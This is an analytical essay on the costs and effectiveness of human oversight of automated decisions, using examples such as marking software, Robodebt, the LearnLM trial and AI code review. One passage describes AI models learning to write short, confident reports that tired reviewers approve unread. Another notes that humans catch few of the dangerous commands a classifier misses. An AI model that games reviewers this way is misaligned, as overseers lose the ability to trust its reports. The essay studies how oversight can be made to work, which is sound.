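Whether this happens depends on what the institution would have done without the rule. Suppose marking software regularly undervalues essays by students who write in a regional dialect, and an assessor catches four in ten of the errors. If the college would have bought the software anyway, the assessor helps those students. If it bought the software only because an assessor would check the marks, the safeguard exposes them to the six in ten errors that the assessor misses. They may still be better off if the previous human markers were even less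 fair, so Green's argument is strongest where nobody has compared the checked software with the markers it replaced.

Green doesn't want governments to let software decide alone. He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why the software suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the software until it was approved. Canada's directive already requires departments to publish their assessments. Green would also require them to show that their officers can catch the software's errors.

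*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, discusses twelve wrong assumptions about oversight. Two concern the technology, such as the belief that software will hand over unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and software work together, including the beliefs that a reviewer has the authority to refuse and that explanations make review better. The last three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and want the right outcome.

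These assumptions have failed in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to people on benefits. Many didn't, because their targets rewarded the number of notices rather than accuracy.

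Explanations can also mislead. EDPS reports that in an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations for antidepressants led to significantly worse choices when they came with limited but easily understood explanations. An institution has to find out which of the twelve assumptions fails in its own case before it chooses a remedy. Permission to override wouldn't have helped these clinicians, and the Polish advisers wouldn't have benefited from a longer explanation on the assessor's screen.

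### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

A reviewer may also get worse with time. Mitchell and colleagues sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". In the short term, a person who approves one harmless request after another stops reading them closely. In the long term, she loses practice at the work because the software does it. A teacher who has spent three years only approving the software's marks may be less able to tell when one is wrong, and a new teacher may never learn to.

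The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation" in 1983. A capable machine leaves its operators only the rare, difficult cases. They are least prepared when they have to step in, because they no longer handle the ordinary ones.

Mitchell and colleagues describe another risk, which arises when developers train AI models using people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever is short and confident, the model will learn to write short, confident reports, which are even easier to approve without thought.

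Research on automation has long documented lapses of attention in people who monitor machines. The evidence on skill loss among language model users is newer and includes self-reports and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with one. The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment, so it can't show how many months of approving marks would lower a teacher's detection rate, or by how much.

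One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and the user has to authorise each step of its plan as it unfolds. This explains why supervising an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it. Their stronger reply is that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. A reviewer who has learned where one model goes wrong may have to learn this again for the next model.

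### What helps reviewers

The best-tested remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the machine's answer. Berger and colleagues examined a version in which a person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers calculated what would have happened by combining judgements that people had already made without help, and didn't run the procedure live.

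The method was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. For a college with 1,000 portfolios, that would mean 220 to 490 extra assessments, and the first assessor would also have to mark every portfolio from scratch.

Accuracy rose only when the AI was right, by about 10 percentage points, because the second person often confirmed a correct answer that people receiving advice had rejected. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by about 12 points, because independent people tended to make the same mistake as the AI. In 100 average cases, the method would preserve about eight more right decisions and miss about three more errors.

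This trade-off is worthwhile if missing an error is as serious as overturning a right decision. If missing an error is more than about three times as serious, ordinary advice is better. The method could therefore be a poor choice for an irreversible fail, unless the college changes what happens after a disagreement. For example, it could hold back every fail that the first assessor disputes, instead of letting a second assessor confirm it.

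Planted errors are mainly a way to measure reviewers' attention, but they can also help reviewers stay attentive. Software used in airport X-ray screening occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into a bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. According to EDPS, the unpredictability keeps screeners alert and the feedback helps them learn, though its paper gives no figure for how many more real weapons they find. EDPS also cites research in which people who had seen a system fail during training showed less automation bias afterwards.

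A test needs enough planted errors to be informative. If a teacher catches four out of ten, her true detection rate could be from about 12 to 74 per cent. If she catches 20 out of 50, the range narrows to about 26 to 55 per cent. A school could reach 50 by pooling several teachers' results, which would also make the test less threatening to each of them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use such records to judge staff, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better.

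The paper also recommends breaks, rotation between reviewing and other work, and regular practice at the task without AI. These are sensible responses to fatigue and lost skill, but the paper doesn't test them. Rotation also has a drawback, since a teacher who moves to another subject every month never learns the software's usual mistakes in any of them.

The evidence that reviewers need time and authority comes mostly from cases where they lacked them. Polish advisers who had neither seldom had a real chance to correct the software, but no experiment described here compared them with advisers given more time. Formal authority may also not be enough. EDPS describes a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more inclined to follow an AI designed to be fair than an unfair one, and tended to put their company's interests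 first. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore ensure that reviewers don't benefit from approving decisions, and remove targets that reward speed.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how these figures fit together. A review pays when

*p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M > c*

Here *p* is the chance that the machine's decision is wrong, *d* is the detection rate and *L* is the loss that a correction avoids, so the first part is the average gain from a review. In the second part, *f* is the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct decision and *M* is the resulting loss. Finally, *c* is the cost of one review.

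With the averages from Berger and colleagues, *p × d* is about 0.10 and *(1 − p) × f* is about 0.14. Even without counting the reviewer's time, *L* would have to be at least a third larger than *M* for the review to be worthwhile.

Suppose software recommends failing some apprentices, and 2 per cent of those recommendations are wrong. A human assessor catches 40 per cent of the wrong ones and overturns 1 per cent of the right ones. Reviewing each portfolio takes him 17 minutes and costs the college about £10. Wrongly passing an apprentice costs £1,000 on average, mostly for extra training later.

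If the apprentice can appeal and get nearly everything back, a wrong fail might cost her £400 in lost wages and worry. The average gain from a review is then 0.02 × 0.4 × £400 = £3.20, and the average loss from wrong overrides is 0.98 × 0.01 × £1,000 = £9.80. The review therefore does more harm than good, even without counting the assessor's pay.

Now suppose her employer will end her contract on Friday and no appeal can be heard before then, so a wrong fail costs her £4,000. The gain rises to £32 and the loss from wrong overrides stays at £9.80, which leaves £22.20, more than twice the cost of the review. The software and the assessor are the same as before, but irreversibility raises *L* because *L* counts only the harm that a later correction couldn't repair.

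Irreversibility can raise *M* as well, because a fire caused by an unqualified electrician whom the assessor wrongly passed can't be undone. The college can avoid much of this problem by allowing the assessor to send a doubtful fail to a second assessor but not to turn it into a pass. A mistaken override then costs perhaps £50 in time and delay, so even an assessor who wrongly questioned 18 per cent of the correct fails would cost the college less than £9 per review. As long as the second assessor gets the result right, the review is still worth its cost when the £4,000 is at stake. If the same assessor could turn fails directly into passes and *M* were £1,000, the average loss would be £176 per review.

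A large *L* can't justify a review that catches almost nothing, because the rule multiplies *L* by *d*. If the assessor's detection rate is zero, the gain is zero whether a wrong fail costs £400 or £4 million. A careless click takes him only a second, but if the college relies on it and drops another check that worked, the review does the hidden harm that Green describes, which the rule leaves out.

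The college also may not bear the loss *L*. The apprentice loses the £4,000, while the college pays for the assessor. If the college counts only its own expenses, such as handling a complaint, it will review too few decisions. This is one reason to make review a legal duty even where an institution's accounts show that review costs more than it saves.

### The rule applied to the LearnLM trial

In the LearnLM trial, tutors reviewed 3,617 drafts and corrected five factual errors, or one per 723 drafts. If each review took 20 seconds, the tutors spent about 20 hours, or four hours per corrected error. Eedi's later simulation implies that a tutor costs about £35 an hour, so each review cost about 19p and each corrected error about £141.

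Nobody knows how many errors the tutors missed, but the calculation doesn't need that number because the five corrections give *p × d* directly. The calculation leaves out wrong overrides, which the trial didn't count. A message that misquotes a student's answer probably confuses her for a few minutes, and preventing that is hardly worth £141. Factual errors alone therefore don't justify having a tutor review every message.

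But the tutors changed 926 messages, mostly to fix the pace, clarity or tone, at a cost of about 76p per change. Stopping a 13-year-old from giving up on a problem could easily be worth that, but deleting an emoji is not. The trial can't show what the average change was worth.

Rare but serious errors affect the result even more. The tutors reported no harmful messages in 3,617 drafts, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,200. If one harmful message to a child does £10,000 of damage and a tutor would always notice it, preventing one such message in every 50,000 drafts would be enough to pay for reviewing them all. The trial was far too small to show whether LearnLM's rate is lower than that, so a school deciding whether to review drafts relies mostly on its own judgement about an unmeasured risk.

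### What happens when the volume grows

The LearnLM trial lasted seven weeks and had a fixed team of tutors. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company for 28 months while AI increased the amount of work its staff had to check. The company's programmers submit each code change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of completed requests per person within a year.

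They roughly reached the target in April 2026. By then, the whole company was producing 3.1 times as many requests as in early 2025, and AI had a part in about 90 per cent of them. The company had only 1.5 times as many code reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review.

The company kept up by having people review a smaller share of requests, down from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of requests, down from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

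The percentages understate the change because the total number of requests grew so much. Of every 100 requests in early 2025, about 11 went without human review. By April 2026, there were 310 requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 went without review. The amount of code that no colleague had looked at therefore grew about ninefold.

The share of requests that undid an earlier change, a rough sign of faulty code, didn't rise. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, the human reviews had never caught much, or the faults haven't been found yet. He and colleagues point out that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that will be hard to maintain. They found no sudden drop in quality but can't rule out a slow one.

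When people reviewed AI-written code, they seem to have taken the review seriously. Requests by AI drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to completion. The company was an unusually favourable case because it had no limit on spending for AI tools. Another firm might have less money for AI reviewers, or have to keep human review for legal reasons and accept the delays.

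A regulator has much less evidence for estimating the cost of human review across a whole country. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) is the draft impact assessment for Britain's new guidance on automated decisions. Its most precise cost estimate is £111 per organisation, for one manager to read the guidance once. The ICO assumes the manager reads 14,184 words at 75 words a minute, which takes three hours and ten minutes at £35 an hour. It calls this a lower bound because several teams in a large organisation may have to read the document.

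The ICO estimates that about 44,000 British businesses use automated decisions. If one person at each business read the guidance, the total cost would be about £4.9 million. The assessment also lists savings of £4.7 million a year in legal advice, but according to a footnote, those savings come from the 2025 Act rather than the guidance.

The ICO doesn't put a price on the larger items, which include changing internal procedures, checking suppliers, testing for fairness, keeping records and answering people who challenge a decision. It also couldn't put a value on the harm that better practice would prevent, or estimate the number of people affected more precisely than "in the millions". It says robust evidence is lacking and promises to look for more before the final version.

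The assessment doesn't estimate the cost of having people review decisions, because it covers only the effects of the guidance and most of that cost comes from the law itself. Reading the guidance takes three hours and ten minutes, long enough for a person to make 570 reviews of 20 seconds each. A business with 570 decisions a day would spend as much on these reviews every day as it spent on reading the guidance once.

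The ICO cites a survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67 per cent reported significant checking. These answers show that review is common, but not how many errors it catches. The ICO also says that when automated decisions go wrong, the people affected often bear the loss instead of the organisation. This is the same problem as the college not counting the apprentice's £4,000.

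### Four ways to choose what a person reviews

An institution that can't afford to review every decision has to choose which ones to review. Suppose a college's software produces 10,000 marks, 200 of them wrong. For 1,000 of the students, the mark decides a place they can't get back later, and an error costs £2,000. For the other students, an error costs £50. Errors are equally common in both groups. A review takes three minutes at £35 an hour and catches 40 per cent of errors, and the college releases no marks until the reviews are finished.

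The college could review all the marks, a random tenth, or only those that decide who gets a place. It could also use a second program to pick the 1,000 most doubtful marks, which in this example contain 60 per cent of the errors.

| Method | Reviews | Errors corrected | Loss avoided | Cost of reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 10,000 | 80 | £19,600 | £17,500 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 8 | £1,960 | £1,750 |
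| Risk tier (marks that decide a place) | 1,000 | 8 | £16,000 | £1,750 |
| AI pre-screening | 1,000 | 48 | £11,760 | £1,750 |

Full review corrects the most errors, but it barely covers its cost, and only because it includes the 1,000 important marks. The other 9,000 reviews cost £15,750 and prevent £3,600 of losses. They also give reviewers thousands more chances to overturn a correct mark, a risk the table doesn't include.

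Full review looks even worse if the college has only 50 hours of reviewers' time. Reviewers could still look at every mark, but for only 18 seconds each. If their detection rate then fell from 40 to 4 per cent, they would correct eight errors, and probably only one of those would affect a place. If they spent the same 50 hours on just the marks that decide a place, they would also correct eight errors, and all eight would affect a place.

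Reviewing a random sample corrects few errors, but it is the only one of the three cheaper methods that shows how the software performs overall. If the errors found share a cause, such as a misread answer key, the college can correct all 10,000 marks. The estimated error rate will be too low unless the college allows for the errors reviewers miss. If the true rate is 2 per cent and reviewers catch 40 per cent of errors, they would find eight in 1,000 marks and might report a rate of 0.8 per cent. The college could estimate the share reviewers catch by planting known errors and counting how many they find.

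EDPS adds that institutions usually sample decisions after they have taken effect, when the harm may already have happened, and that sampling doesn't protect people outside the sample. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low, and including different groups of people in the sample. If marks decide who gets a place, the college would have to finish checking them before releasing them.

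A risk tier works well when the serious losses are concentrated and the college knows where they are. It is the most direct way to apply the rule about irreversible decisions. It fails if the college puts a decision in the wrong tier, perhaps because it didn't know an employer would act on a mark. If every error did the same harm, the tier would do no better than a random sample, and pre-screening would be the best of the three cheaper methods.

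Pre-screening raises *p*, because the marks that reach a person are more likely to be wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 122 uncertain test items went to people, and the AI had got 76 of them wrong. But a reviewer's detection rate may be low on such items, since they tend to be hard for people too. When participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI had got right. On the items it had got wrong, which the screening is meant to find, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

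Human review can also add little after a good automated screen. In Anthropic's test, people had refused only about 5 per cent of the dangerous commands that the classifier let through. A college deciding whether to add a human reviewer after a screening program should use the reviewer's detection rate for the errors the program misses, which may be far below the rate for errors in general.

These methods work better together. The college in the example could have assessors mark the 1,000 decisive scripts before they see the software's marks, use the second program to pick a few hundred of the others, and draw a small random sample from the rest. The sample would show how many errors the second program misses. If it misses many, the college could move reviewers to the unchecked scripts before releasing the remaining marks.
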